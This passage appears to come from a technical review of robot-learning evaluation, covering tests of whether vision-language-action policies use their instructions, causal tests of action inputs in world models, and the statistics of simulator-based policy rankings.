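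When a policy's score drops after an input is changed, careful test design can rule out unfamiliarity as the cause. Policies that score high on LIBERO score lower on its altered versions, LIBERO-Pro and LIBERO-Plus. But Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* that the altered scenes and instructions lie outside the training data, so a drop may only show weak generalisation. In their own test, on the SIMPLER simulator, they reversed an instruction so that it asked for the yellow block on the green one instead of green on yellow. Of the four policies tested, the two weaker ones dropped most, while the two stronger ones coped with the change. Both orders appear about equally often in the training data, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the weaker policies' drops.

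### Passing a benchmark without reading the instructions

Jiang and colleagues also built a policy that never receives text. This probe has about 0.09 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for OpenVLA. It consists of a pretrained image network and a small output network, with no language encoder and no pretraining on large robot datasets. In place of the instruction, it uses the task's number to look up a code learned during training.

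| Benchmark | Probe | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| CALVIN, unfamiliar scene (tasks completed out of 5) | 3.24 | 4.78 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, two-armed tasks in randomised scenes | 59.4% | 96.1% |
| RoboCasa, kitchen tasks | 18.8% | 79.2% |
| SIMPLER, WidowX arm | 0.0% | 97.9% |

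The probe's figures are slightly inflated because Jiang and colleagues tuned it separately for each suite and reported the best of several checkpoints on that same suite. This is unlikely to matter much for LIBERO, where the probe is within a point of the best result on three of the four suites.

A single policy that solves a benchmark without language proves that the benchmark can be solved that way, and the probe is such a policy for LIBERO. The probe can't process text, but it still has information about which task it is performing. On LIBERO-Goal, where OpenVLA-OFT needed readable text, the probe succeeds because its code specifies the goal. LIBERO therefore requires a policy to distinguish between a fixed set of tasks, but not to understand a sentence.

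The probe provides no evidence for the claim that "VLAs ignore language", which is about other policies. Jiang and colleagues make the same point with the example of a written driving test, which both a good driver and someone who has memorised the answers can pass. OpenVLA-OFT's collapse on LIBERO-Goal contradicts the general claim.

The low scores are weaker evidence than the high ones. Jiang and colleagues read them as a sign that RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa and SIMPLER have no such shortcut, but a small network with no robot pretraining may fail because its perception or control is poor, and a different probe might still succeed. For example, on SIMPLER, where the probe scored zero, they also trained a separate policy of 22 million parameters for each task, using 120 scripted demonstrations recorded in simulation very close to the test conditions. Together these policies succeeded in 91 of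 96 trials, one fewer than X-VLA, a VLA with 0.9 billion parameters. A policy that performs only one task needs no instruction, so it seems SIMPLER can also be passed without language if the training data are close enough to the test.

### Separating the word from the place

Another way to test whether a policy uses its instruction is to keep the wording fixed and move the objects. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, put five household objects in front of a simulated arm and named one for it to grasp. They trained policies at four levels of difficulty. At the easiest, each object stayed within a 4 by 6 cm patch around a fixed spot, which is close to LIBERO's placement. At the hardest, objects could be anywhere in a 35 by 50 cm area.

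The table reports grasping separately from choosing the right object. "Success" means the arm holds the named object at the end. "Grasped anything" means it picked up some object at some point. "Reached" means the gripper finished within 5 cm of the named object. Each row covers 100 episodes. SmolVLA is a small VLA with 0.45 billion parameters.

| Policy and placement | Success | Grasped anything | Reached |
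|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, small patches | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| SmolVLA, medium patches | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| SmolVLA, large patches | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| SmolVLA, anywhere | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| π0.5, large patches | 10% | 11% | 60% |
| π0.5, anywhere | 6% | 15% | 16% |

Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policies keep their grasping skill but lose the connection to the instruction. The table supports this only in part. With medium and large patches, SmolVLA nearly always finished at the right object but often failed to pick it up, so most of its failures were bad grasps. With objects placed anywhere, choosing and grasping collapsed together. Training on 100,000 demonstrations instead of 10,000 made no meaningful difference to SmolVLA there. (Another table in the paper gives success rates of 42% and 48% for medium and large patches, so small differences should carry little weight.)

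The second test separates the two explanations better. Each object appeared in three of five regions during training and in the other two during testing, so only the pairings of object and region were new. SmolVLA's success fell from 44% to 0, and it reached the named object in 2% of episodes instead of 100%. It still grasped something in 31 of the 100 episodes. An arm that ignored the word and took one of the five objects at random would have picked the right one in about six of those 31. The most likely explanation is that SmolVLA used the word as a cue to where the object had been during training, so it would be wrong to describe even this complete failure as ignoring language.

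*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) introduces a benchmark called BeTTER, in which one task asks a robot to pick one of two objects by its position ("top" or "bottom") or its colour ("red" or "blue"). The test recombines familiar objects and positions, and guessing gives 50%. The VLA GR00T-N1.6 chose correctly every time for each position word and 5% of the time for each colour word. A policy that ignored the colour words would have been right about half the time, so the model must have been responding to them in the wrong way. The paper's explanation is that it had learned to move down when the instruction said "red". The average of the four results, 52.5%, hides this because it is close to what a policy that ignored its instruction would score.

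Another VLA, Being-H0.5, scored 100% for "top" and 95% for "red" when the red object was at the top, but 30% for "bottom" and 45% for "blue". It tended to choose the upper object. π0.5 scored between 35% and 70%. Every score is a multiple of 5%, which suggests 20 trials per score. With so few trials, none of π0.5's scores differs clearly from guessing.

In Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSemanticBench*, the instruction is a quiz. The robot reads a multiple-choice question and has to pick the block that carries the right answer. To separate choosing from grasping, Yu and colleagues divide the task success rate (TSR) by the rate at which the robot grasps any block (GSR), then rescale the result so that random choice among *N* blocks scores 0 and perfect choice scores 1:

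nSG = (TSR/GSR − 1/*N*) / (1 − 1/*N*)

On arithmetic questions with four possible answers, π0.5 had a success rate of 32.8% and a score of 0.113. These figures imply that it grasped a block in about 98% of episodes and chose the right one in about a third of those, compared with a quarter by chance. Its average score over six suites was 0.052, the highest of nine VLAs. The lowest was −0.194.

These results suggest that most of the policies cannot turn an answer into a choice of block, which is a narrower claim than saying they ignore the words. A policy that cannot multiply might still follow "pick block B" perfectly, so that simpler instruction would be a sensible control. The negative scores also need caution, because Yu and colleagues count an episode as successful only if the block reaches the answer zone when they describe the task, but mention only grasping when they define the metric.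 If the stricter rule applied, a robot that chose correctly and then dropped the block would look as if it had chosen wrongly.

### Whether a test has to be long

The BeTTER study also argues that short tests are "structurally incapable of revealing deep reasoning deficits". Its evidence comes from a physical arm running π0.5, fine-tuned on 100 demonstrations. The short task was to put a lemon in a basket. The policy did so whenever the lemon was on the table, and stayed still when the lemon was already in the basket. It behaved incorrectly only when there was no lemon, and BeTTER accepts that this proves little because the task was then impossible.

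The long task was to put all the fruit, a lemon and a mangosteen, in the basket. Each fruit could start on the table, start in the basket or be absent, which gives nine arrangements. The policy failed in three of them. When the lemon was on the table and there was no mangosteen, it packed the lemon and then grasped at the spot where the mangosteen usually lay. When the lemon was already in the basket, it froze if the mangosteen was on the table and moved aimlessly if there was none. A simulated task gave a similar result. Three VLAs learned to pack a burger and then fries, and a burger and then a drink, and then had to pack fries and then a drink. They succeeded in 0 to 15% of episodes, compared with 40 to 75% on the sequences they had learned, and tended to reach for the burger first.

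These failures are informative, but the general claim about short tests is too strong. BeTTER's own colour test scores a single choice between two objects, and it clearly exposed GR00T-N1.6's shortcut because following the instruction and following the shortcut led to different objects. Longer tasks have more points where the two can diverge, but they also bring back the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The demonstrations used standard starting arrangements, so they probably never included the lemon in the basket with the arm in its starting position. The policy may have frozen because the situation was new, whatever its ability to reason. The results for the physical arm also give one outcome per arrangement without the number of trials, so it isn't clear how consistent the behaviour was.

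### When actions stand in for the past

Researchers can check a result about a policy by running the policy again with a different instruction. A world model trained on recordings is harder to check, because they can't find out what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. They therefore often replace the actions in the model's input and see whether its predictions get worse. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (Xu, Chen and Li, 2026), a preprint that starts from biological experiments, shows that this test can produce an apparent effect where there is none.

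Suppose that a hidden condition, present in half of all episodes, raises an outcome from 0 to 1. An operator can see the condition and has a button that does nothing, which they press in 90% of episodes when the condition is present and 10% when it is absent. A model given the button press but not the condition should predict 0.9 after a press and 0.1 otherwise, for a mean squared error of 0.09. Without the button press, its best prediction is always 0.5, and the error is 0.25. Removing this action from the model's inputs nearly triples the error, even though the button has no effect on the outcome.

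Recorded actions carry this kind of information whenever they are autocorrelated (each action depends on earlier ones) and those earlier actions or their causes lie outside the history that the model receives. The future actions then give the model information about the missing history. Xu and colleagues simulated 256 repetitions of an experiment with twelve units in which the actions had no effect. Swapping in another unit's actions produced a false effect in up to 249 repetitions, setting the actions to zero in up to 246, and retraining without them in up to 236. With 512 units, swapping and zeroing produced a false effect in all 256 repetitions for each of the four models, because the correlation is real and larger samples make it easier to detect. A better predictor also learns the correlation better.

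The next version was closer to robot video. A blob moves around a small image, and the model sees only the last two frames. The actions do not move the blob, but they carry information about where it used to be, because the program that picks them favours the direction from the blob's position six steps earlier towards the centre. Replacement tests still showed an effect in 64 to 100% of episodes, depending on the model and the conditions.

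These tests correctly show that the model uses its action input, but they do not show that the actions affect the outcome. If the actions have no effect, a planner that relied on the model would choose between actions that change the prediction but not the outcome. Confusing the two is probably a risk with robot recordings, because a person steering an arm by remote control reacts to things that are no longer in the input of a model with a short memory.

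### Comparing the recorded action with others that could have occurred

Xu and colleagues avoid the problem with a randomisation test, which requires the recorded actions to have been drawn at random according to a known rule. At each step, the researcher draws 127 alternative actions from the same rule, given the same information the rule used at that step. The world model then scores how well each of the 128 actions explains what happened next. If actions have no effect, the recorded action is interchangeable with the alternatives, because they all carry the same information about the past. If the recorded action keeps scoring better than the alternatives, actions do affect what happens next.

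The test turns the scores into positive weights and calculates an e-value, which is 128 times the recorded action's share of the total weight. The e-value is 1 if all the weights are equal and 64 if the recorded action has half the total. When actions have no effect, the e-value averages 1, and so does the product of the e-values from successive steps. The product therefore reaches 20 in at most 5% of such cases, so Xu and colleagues report an effect when it does. A poor world model makes the test less likely to detect a real effect, but can't increase the rate of false alarms.

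Adding up scores over thousands of pixels causes a different failure. If the model makes the same small mistake about an action at every pixel, the mistakes add up and the recorded action scores very badly. Xu and colleagues discovered this when their first registered analysis failed on cells engineered to respond to light. The logarithm of the e-value was −9,576, even though the response is well established. Their eventual remedy was to multiply the scores by each of a fixed series of fractions (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on) and average the resulting e-values, giving most of the weight to the fraction that worked best on separate validation data.

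They registered a test of this version on iVideoGPT, a published world model they had not trained, using BAIR, a 2017 collection of videos of a robot arm pushing objects. It detected an effect of the recorded commands in 155 of 159 trajectories, more than the 120 required by the registered rule. When they replaced the recorded commands with labels they had drawn themselves, so that the true answer was "no effect", it reported an effect in none.

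The count of 155 detections depends on a rule that Xu and colleagues reconstructed because they could not establish what software and settings had generated the commands in 2017. They assumed that each command was drawn independently of the others and of the scene, and took their alternatives from commands in other trajectories. The records are consistent with this, since successive commands were almost uncorrelated and the commands showed no dependence on the arm's position near the edge of the workspace. A second reconstruction gave 156 detections and agreed with the first on 158 trajectories. But if the original program had, for example, steered the arm towards objects, the alternatives would lack information that the recorded commands had, and the stand-in problem would return. The result with random labels doesn't depend on the assumption that commands were drawn independently.

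Motor commands were already known to move a robot arm, so the count of 155 measures the test's ability to detect a known effect. The experiment does not show that the randomisation test is better than simple replacement on robot data, because replacement reported an effect in 151 trajectories with the recorded commands and in only 4 with the random labels, which carried no information about the past. The evidence that replacement gives wrong results comes from simulations, including some that attach artificial outcomes to real command records.

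### Controls, and cases the test was not built on

A test of whether a model uses an input should first give the right answer in a case where the input has no effect (a negative control) and in one where it does (a positive control). For claims about language, Jiang and colleagues' probe could provide both. It has no text input, so swapping the written instruction cannot affect it, and any measured effect must be noise. Swapping its task code should send it to a different goal, and a test that misses this would probably also miss a VLA's use of language. Some noise is inevitable. When Jiang and colleagues redrew LIBERO's starting positions and ran 10,000 rollouts per policy, success rates moved by up to 0.6 percentage points.

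A test can also pass a negative control simply because it is too insensitive. In the blob experiment, Xu and colleagues deliberately gave their test the wrong alternatives, drawing actions by their overall frequency and ignoring the blob's earlier position. They expected many false alarms but got none, because the version of the score they used could detect almost nothing. With a more sensitive score, the same wrong alternatives produced false alarms in at least 98% of episodes. They planned this second analysis after seeing the first result and label it exploratory. It still shows why passing a negative control is weak evidence unless the same test, with the same settings, also passes a positive control.

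Both controls also have to work on models and tasks that played no part in the test's design. An earlier remedy for the pixel problem estimated a single fraction from the data. It worked in all twelve of Xu and colleagues' synthetic settings that imitated the cell experiment, and then in a registered test on a cell recording that none of them had opened. But on DIAMOND, a published world model for Atari games, it detected no effect in any of 96 segments of play, although the actions visibly moved the player, paddle or ball. Averaging over the fixed series of fractions detected the effect in all 96. In another registered study, the weighted version met its target in 24 of 26 Atari games with a second published model and in all six control tasks with a third.

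False alarms were rare in all three registered studies of published models, with 14 in 26,664 tests overall. But many of those tests applied different scores to the same recordings, so there were far fewer independent units. All three studies were also limited to one step ahead.

There is much less evidence on whether robot policies use language. Emukpere and colleagues ran their test of new pairings on SmolVLA alone. BeTTER's colour test covered three VLAs, and two of them failed in quite different ways, so a fourth could behave differently again. To support a claim about VLAs in general, researchers would need to test many new policies. For every scene, they would record in advance which object a policy should take if it follows the words and which if it follows the familiar location, and report the choices separately for each instruction.

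## Claims that a cheap test ranks robot policies

Comparing policies on a physical robot is slow because someone has to reset the scene after every trial, and testing four policies 20 times each in six scenes takes 480 trials. Researchers therefore want a faster test that puts policies in the same order as real trials would. Candidates include success in a physics simulator, error on recorded actions, and success in videos that a world model generates. Checking a claim that such a test works requires policies with known real results, and the choice of those policies can largely determine whether the claim appears to hold.

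### Order, differences and absolute rates

The most modest claim is that simulation ranks policies in the right order, so the policy with the highest simulated score will also do best on the robot. That is enough for someone choosing which checkpoint to keep. A more ambitious claim is that the differences between scores are also right, so a 10-point gain in simulation means a gain of about 10 points on the robot. A team would need this to judge whether an improvement is worth another month of data collection. The most ambitious claim is that the absolute success rate is right, which matters to a buyer who will install the robot only if it succeeds 95% of the time.

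Suppose three policies succeed in 30%, 60% and 90% of real trials but in 10%, 20% and 30% of simulated ones. The simulation ranks the policies correctly, but its success rates, and therefore the differences between them, are a third of the real ones.

Most studies report the Pearson correlation coefficient. Let *R*<sub>i</sub> be policy *i*'s real score, *S*<sub>i</sub> its score on the cheap test, and *R̄* and *S̄* the averages over all *N* policies. Then

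*r* = Σ(*R*<sub>i</sub> − *R̄*)(*S*<sub>i</sub> − *S̄*) / √[Σ(*R*<sub>i</sub> − *R̄*)² × Σ(*S*<sub>i</sub> − *S̄*)²]

The coefficient is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Multiplying all the simulated scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change it, so it is 1 for the three policies above. A high value is therefore no evidence that the absolute rates are right, or that a 10-point gain in simulation means 10 points on the robot. A study that claims this kind of accuracy should also report the average error in percentage points.

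The other common measure is the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, which these studies take from the work on SIMPLER:

MMRV = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>j</sub> |*R*<sub>i</sub> − *R*<sub>j</sub>| × **1**[(*S*<sub>i</sub> < *S*<sub>j</sub>) ≠ (*R*<sub>i</sub> < *R*<sub>j</sub>)]

The last factor is 1 if the two lists disagree about whether policy *i* is worse than policy *j*, and 0 if they agree. Each policy therefore contributes the largest real difference between it and any policy that the cheap test puts on the wrong side of it. The MMRV is the average of these contributions, so 0 means a perfect order, and misordering two policies that are 60 points apart is penalized far more than misordering two that are one point apart.

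Here is an invented set of five policies, one of which hardly works at all.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Largest real gap to a misordered policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 45% | 15 points (D) |
| B | 55% | 50% | 10 points (D) |
| C | 50% | 55% | 10 points (A) |
| D | 45% | 60% | 15 points (A) |
| E | 5% | 5% | none |

The simulator ranks the first four policies in exactly the reverse of their real order. Both columns average 43%, so the real scores differ from their average by 17, 12, 7, 2 and −38 points, and the simulated scores by 2, 7, 12, 17 and −38. The products of these differences are 34, 84, 84, 34 and 1,444, which add up to 1,680. The squared differences add up to 1,930 in each column, so *r* = 1,680/1,930 = 0.87. Many researchers would call that a strong correlation, but it depends on policy E, and the coefficient without E is −1.

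Spearman's rank correlation is less easily fooled. It is 0 with E and −1 without.

The MMRV is (15 + 10 + 10 + 15 + 0)/5 = 10 points, or 0.10, and it rises only to 0.125 without E. Whether such a value is good depends on how far apart the policies are. With E included, the worst possible order would give 0.49, so 0.10 looks respectable. But the simulator's 0.125 for the other four policies is the worst value possible for that set. An MMRV is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also gives the worst value that the same policies could have produced.

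### Physics simulators built from real scenes

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds simulated copies of real scenes from video. A user films a scene for two to five minutes, and software turns the video into a three-dimensional model made of many small coloured discs, a technique called Gaussian splatting. A physics engine computes how the arm and the objects move, and the system renders the camera views from the discs. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work. Unlike SIMPLER, PolaRiS can also render the view from a moving wrist camera, which most recent generalist policies need.

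The real trials used DROID, a widely shared set-up with a Franka arm and two cameras, one on the wrist. In each of six scenes at two institutions, Jain and colleagues ran every policy 20 times on the robot and 50 times in simulation, on tasks such as stacking blocks or putting scissors in a container. They scored each run by how far the policy got through the task's steps. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 over the six scenes, and the lowest was 0.81.

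Three other tests did worse on the same policies. Error on recorded actions correlated weakly with real performance, as it did in the SIMPLER comparison. Ctrl-World, an open video world model, often showed objects moving in impossible ways when the gripper touched something. People who scored its videos ranked the policies poorly, with an MMRV of 0.22.

LIBERO also failed, even though Jain and colleagues tested it under conditions that favored it. They fine-tuned each policy on LIBERO-90, the largest of the LIBERO datasets, ran 4,500 rollouts per policy, and reported whichever of three training lengths correlated best with the real results. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, yet their performance on the real robot ranged from poor to very good. A rate of 92% over 4,500 rollouts has a margin of error of less than one percentage point, so random variation doesn't explain the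 mismatch. After fine-tuning, the policies' success on LIBERO's tasks had little to do with how well they performed on a real table.

PolaRiS can rank policies only after they have had some extra training. When Jain and colleagues ran the original policies in the simulator, the correlation was too low to rank them. They therefore fine-tuned each policy for 1,000 steps on a mixture of real data and about 350 simulated demonstrations. The demonstrations came from 15 scenes that shared no objects with the test scenes. Fine-tuning may help because the policies were apparently sensitive to small visual differences, such as missing shadows between objects. In a further experiment, the policy π0-FAST did as well as before with real camera images and simulated motion, but its performance dropped by about 25% over three tasks with simulated images and real motion.

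The simulated score therefore comes from a slightly altered copy of each policy, so the fine-tuning is part of the diagnostic. Anyone who tests PolaRiS on new policies has to keep the simulator, the fine-tuning demonstrations and the number of training steps fixed. The number of steps matters because training for too long made the correlation worse.

PolaRiS is good evidence that the method works in new scenes, since none of its six scenes contributed to the fine-tuning data. Its evidence about new policies is much weaker. Jain and colleagues describe four policies (π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and a simpler model called PaliGemma-binning), though a table of training settings also lists another version of π0. With four policies, if real and simulated scores were unrelated and normally distributed, every value of *r* between −1 and 1 would be equally likely, so a coefficient of 0.9 or more in either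 direction would arise by chance one time in ten. The six scenes are not six independent tests, because the same policies appear in all of them.

*RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automated scene construction further. It built each simulated scene from a single frame of an existing robot video, using models to identify objects, guess their shapes and estimate their physical properties. It then compared six VLAs in about a hundred of these scenes. Crowdworkers made 8,749 pairwise judgements of which policy had performed better, and a vision-language model separately scored each policy's progress. Both methods ranked the six policies in the same order.

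That match shows that the automatic scoring agrees with human judgments of simulated videos, but it is no evidence about real robots, because both were based on the same simulations. To compare simulation with reality, Jangir and colleagues recreated a single task, putting a carrot on a plate, and ran three of the policies. RoboVLM and SpatialVLA succeeded both in simulation and on the robot, and Octo failed in both. Choosing one of the three policies at random to fail would match the real result a third of the time.

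Jangir and colleagues explain that a broader comparison would require rebuilding many recorded scenes exactly, which is difficult, and that their system is meant to replace this kind of work. But a replacement needs more validation than a supplement does. All the VLAs they compared scored much higher on their version of SIMPLER's four scenes than on their own 70 scenes from the same source of videos. They suggest that SIMPLER may overestimate performance, but the automatically built scenes could also be too hard because of errors in the objects' shapes or weights. Only real trials could distinguish these explanations.

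### Video models as evaluators

A video world model avoids the need to build objects and set their physical properties. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) fine-tunes the video generator Veo 2 on robot data to predict the views from four cameras, given the current images and the robot's planned poses. The test is closed-loop because the policy chooses its next movements from the generated images, and the model then generates what follows.

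The team compared eight variants of its Gemini Robotics On-Device policy on a two-armed robot, across five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typing errors, were rephrased or were in another language. Each generated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it had succeeded. The predicted success rates ranked the variants accurately and rose roughly linearly with the real rates, but were too low. The study therefore supports using generated episodes to choose between variants, but counts against using the raw predicted rates to decide whether a robot is ready for use.

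All eight variants came from one model and one large collection of demonstrations, which could make them easier to rank. If errors in the generated images lower every variant's predicted rate by about the same amount, the order stays the same. The same errors might affect a policy with a different image network much more, or hardly at all, and its rank could then change for reasons unrelated to its skill. The PolaRiS results make this a serious possibility, because the policies there had to be fine-tuned on simulated images before they were ranked correctly.

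*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest agreement so far. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and a video model trained on them tends to predict success even when the actions should lead to failure. Tu and colleagues trained their model, HF-WM, first on human and robot videos, then on deliberately altered actions, such as opening the gripper too early. In the second stage, automatic scorers rewarded the model for generating videos that followed the actions and looked physically plausible.

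The HF-WM evaluation used six policies from RoboArena, a benchmark in which people at different sites run policies on real DROID robots and score the results. Each policy had 90 sessions, matched across the six. GPT-5 classified each generated video as a success or failure. The predicted and real success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 and a rank correlation of 0.956, and they differed by 2.41 percentage points on average. The MMRV was (1/90)/6, or about 0.002, and came entirely from a predicted tie between two policies whose real results differed by one success in 90.

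An average error of 2.41 points is suspiciously small. If a policy's true success rate lay between 20% and 80%, and two teams each ran it 90 times on real robots, their results would typically differ by about 5 or 6 points through chance alone. HF-WM's error was probably smaller because it was reconstructing particular sessions. It received the first image and the policy's sequence of actions, apparently the one the robot had carried out, and the policy never had to respond to a generated image. Such actions can reveal the outcome, since a robot that reaches for the same spot twice has probably missed the first time. This is a version of the problem Xu and colleagues described, in which recorded actions serve as a proxy for events missing from the model's input.

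The result is still useful because it shows that HF-WM and GPT-5 together can usually work out from a policy's actions how well it did. But if the actions come from real trials, the robot has already run the trials that the test was supposed to replace. Evaluating a policy that has never run on a robot would require the policy to act on images generated by HF-WM, as in the Veo study. The figures above don't show how accurate HF-WM would be in that case.

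### When one weak policy produces the correlation

The problem with policy E in the invented example also occurs in real data. In *AnyRank*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) developed a sequential testing method, which decides during an evaluation which policy to run next. The method can start from a guess about the ranking, so they checked how good a world model's guesses would be. They ran seven RoboArena policies in Ctrl-World in 40 randomly chosen scenes and compared the results with the policies' average progress on real robots.

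The correlation was high when all seven policies were included, but only 0.05 without PG-Bin. PG-Bin's average progress was 0.051 on a scale from 0 to 1, far below the other six policies, which scored between 0.350 and 0.459.

PG-Bin alone accounts for 94% of the variation in the seven policies' real scores, measured by squared differences from the average. Suppose a world model's scores had the same spread as the real ones, and it correctly gave PG-Bin a low score but ordered the other six policies almost at random. Its Pearson coefficient would still be about 0.95.

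Ctrl-World may still be able to rank good policies, because the six are so similar that even real trials struggle to rank them. Badithela and colleagues also estimated each policy's performance from 20 real trials they had set aside, and these estimates ranked the six poorly too. Even with more than 5,000 real evaluations, their method could not separate three of the six from one another at 90% confidence. A perfect simulator limited to 40 scenes might also have misordered them. The high correlation over seven policies shows that the world model can identify a very weak policy, but doesn't show whether it can compare good ones.

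The finding is directly relevant to PolaRiS. In addition to running their own trials, Jain and colleagues compared PolaRiS's simulated scores with RoboArena's and found a correlation of 0.98. Their weakest type of policy, PaliGemma-binning, appears to be the one that Badithela and colleagues call PG-Bin. In the RoboArena averages that Badithela and colleagues list, π0.5 scores 0.476, π0-FAST 0.455, π0 0.351 and PG-Bin 0.047. A simulator that produced the same four scores but reversed the top three would still have a correlation of 0.87 with reality, and one that swapped only π0.5 and π0-FAST would have a correlation above 0.99. A coefficient of 0.98 is therefore reasonable evidence that PolaRiS can tell strong policies from mediocre ones, but it can't show which of the top two is better.

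HF-WM does fairly well on the same check. Tu and colleagues give no coefficient without their weakest policy, but they do report Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on counting pairs of policies in the same or the opposite order. Its value of 0.929, together with the MMRV, implies that 13 of the 15 pairs came out in the same order and the other two were tied in one list or the other, not reversed. Removing any single policy would leave ten pairs, at least eight of them in the right order, so one outlier cannot explain the agreement. The study's weakness is where its actions came from.

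A nearly perfect correlation can also result from comparing too few distinct policies. Badithela and colleagues list six comparisons between simulation and hardware for policies from the Toyota Research Institute, with coefficients from −0.55 to 0.997. The highest is for a task in which the robot pushes a coaster to a mug. That comparison covers three policies, and 50 real trials of each were not enough to separate two of them. Two almost identical policies and a third that differs give little more than two distinct points on a graph, and a straight line fits any two points.

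Results also vary by task. In another set of experiments, Badithela and colleagues compared the real-world performance of π0, π0.5 and policies trained for a single task with their scores in a video world model. The correlation was 0.89 for folding a towel and 0.18 for putting a carrot in a bowl. One possible reason is that the two tasks used different versions of the world model, but the main text and the appendix are inconsistent about which version the towel task used. Even for towel folding, using the world model's ranking only reduced the number of real trials needed from 204 to 195.

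### Predicting what a change will cost

A cheap test can also rank conditions instead of policies, by predicting which changes to the scene will harm a given policy most. The Gemini Robotics Team uses the term "predictive red teaming", from a 2025 paper by Majumdar and colleagues, to mean using edited scenes to search for a policy's weak points without first trying those scenes on a robot.

The team predicted the effect of four changes: a coloured cloth in the background, a small unfamiliar toy on the table, a large one, and an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle. An image editor added each change to a photograph from the overhead camera, and a version of Veo generated the other three views. The policy then acted in the generated video. Afterwards, the team recreated the edited scenes as closely as it could with physical objects and ran the policy there.

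For the team's strongest policy, the model predicted that the toys would reduce success the least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object the most. The real trials gave nearly the same order, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a Pearson coefficient of 0.86. The predicted success rates were again too low. With so few conditions, one especially harmful change can produce a high correlation, just as one very weak policy can.

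This comes closer to a prospective test than the comparisons above, because the edited scenes existed before their physical copies. In a fully prospective test, the predicted rates would also be recorded before the first hardware trial. This matters because people decided which generated episodes counted as successes, and someone who knows that the real robot failed may judge an ambiguous video more harshly. A dated file of scores, or judges who have seen none of the real trials, would solve this problem.

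The team also compared five checkpoints under each change. Predictions matched real results well for the cloth and the toys. When the robot had to handle an unfamiliar object, all the policies did so badly that they could hardly be ranked. The videos were still informative because they showed how the policy went wrong. For example, the policy headed for a banana, a more familiar object, when it was told to put a pink brush in a bowl. This kind of prediction is easier to refute than a success rate, since an observer only has to record which object the real robot approaches.

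*IndustrialVLA-Bench* gives some reason to doubt that success on ordinary tasks, a simpler measure, predicts success on altered ones. Across its six checkpoints, the rank correlation between the two was −0.37, so the checkpoints that did best on the ordinary tasks tended, if anything, to do worse on the altered ones. The paper rightly calls this figure descriptive, since six checkpoints would produce a coefficient at least that far from zero about half the time even if the two rankings were unrelated. The result can't establish that success on ordinary tasks is misleading, but it doesn't support treating ordinary success as a good guide.

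The ranking of policies can also depend on a benchmark's scenes. In RobotArena ∞, π0 and X-VLA led in the scenes based on one robot dataset. In the scenes based on another, X-VLA scored 0% and RoboVLM came first with 19%. Both sets are simulated, so this is weak evidence about real performance, but it shows that a ranking claim needs a stated scope too. A ranking from a simulated kitchen may be right for the real kitchen but wrong for a workshop, even if the simulator reproduces both faithfully, because the real ranking may differ between them.

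### A test that could refute a ranking claim

A convincing test needs policies of similar strength from families that were not used to develop the simulator. Otherwise, the test may only show that the simulator can identify a policy that hardly works, or one whose visual errors the simulator's developers have already corrected for. The test should include at least six such policies, each from a separate training run. The scenes should also be new to the simulator and absent from any data used to fine-tune the policies for it.

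The policies should be similar in strength but not identical, however. If the real trials can't separate two policies, there is no ranking to check the cheap test against. One solution is to count only the pairs that the real trials separate, by a rule fixed in advance, and report how many of these the cheap test ordered correctly. Researchers could then compare that number with how many of the same pairs a second, smaller batch of real trials orders correctly. The 20 trials that Badithela and colleagues set aside served a similar purpose. They showed that real trials shared a failure that a reader might otherwise have blamed on Ctrl-World.

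Outliers also need a rule, because someone who can remove a policy after seeing the results could just as easily remove the one that lowers an otherwise high correlation. It is safer to leave out each policy in turn and report the full range of coefficients, which would extend down to −1 in the invented example. A graph with one labelled point per policy also helps and takes little effort.

Before the real trials begin, the researchers should record the predicted order of the policies, the differences between them and their success rates, then judge each prediction separately against the results. The Veo study would pass on order and fail on absolute success rates, and reporting both is more useful than reporting a single coefficient. The procedure fixed in advance must also specify the person or model that judges the videos, since replacing GPT-5 with another model could change the scores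 even if the simulation stayed the same.

This standard is stricter than necessary when a laboratory wants only to discard its worst checkpoints before using the robot, as is often the case. A test that can identify very weak policies is good enough for that, and Ctrl-World may already qualify. The evidence for such a test should be how often it would lead the laboratory to discard a policy that would have done well. Success at this screening doesn't justify using the same scores to decide which of two good policies is better.

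Passing all of these tests shows only that a simulator can evaluate finished policies. Different experiments are needed to test whether greater accuracy also makes it better for training policies.

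## Claims that a world model's accuracy predicts the policy trained in it

Developers who train a policy inside a world model instead of on a robot might reasonably expect a more accurate model to produce a better policy. If it reliably did, they could choose a model by its error on a few minutes of recorded data, without training a policy in every candidate.

Research on reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trying to increase a numerical reward, gives reason to doubt these claims. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that systems that use a world model solve two separate problems. Training chooses the model's weights *θ* to maximize Σ log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the log-likelihood of the recorded next states *s′* given the states *s* and actions *a* before them. Control then chooses actions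 to maximize the expected sum of rewards, Σ *r*(*s*, *a*). Training the model does not use the reward, so a prediction error that ruins the task may lower the likelihood no more than one that doesn't affect the task.

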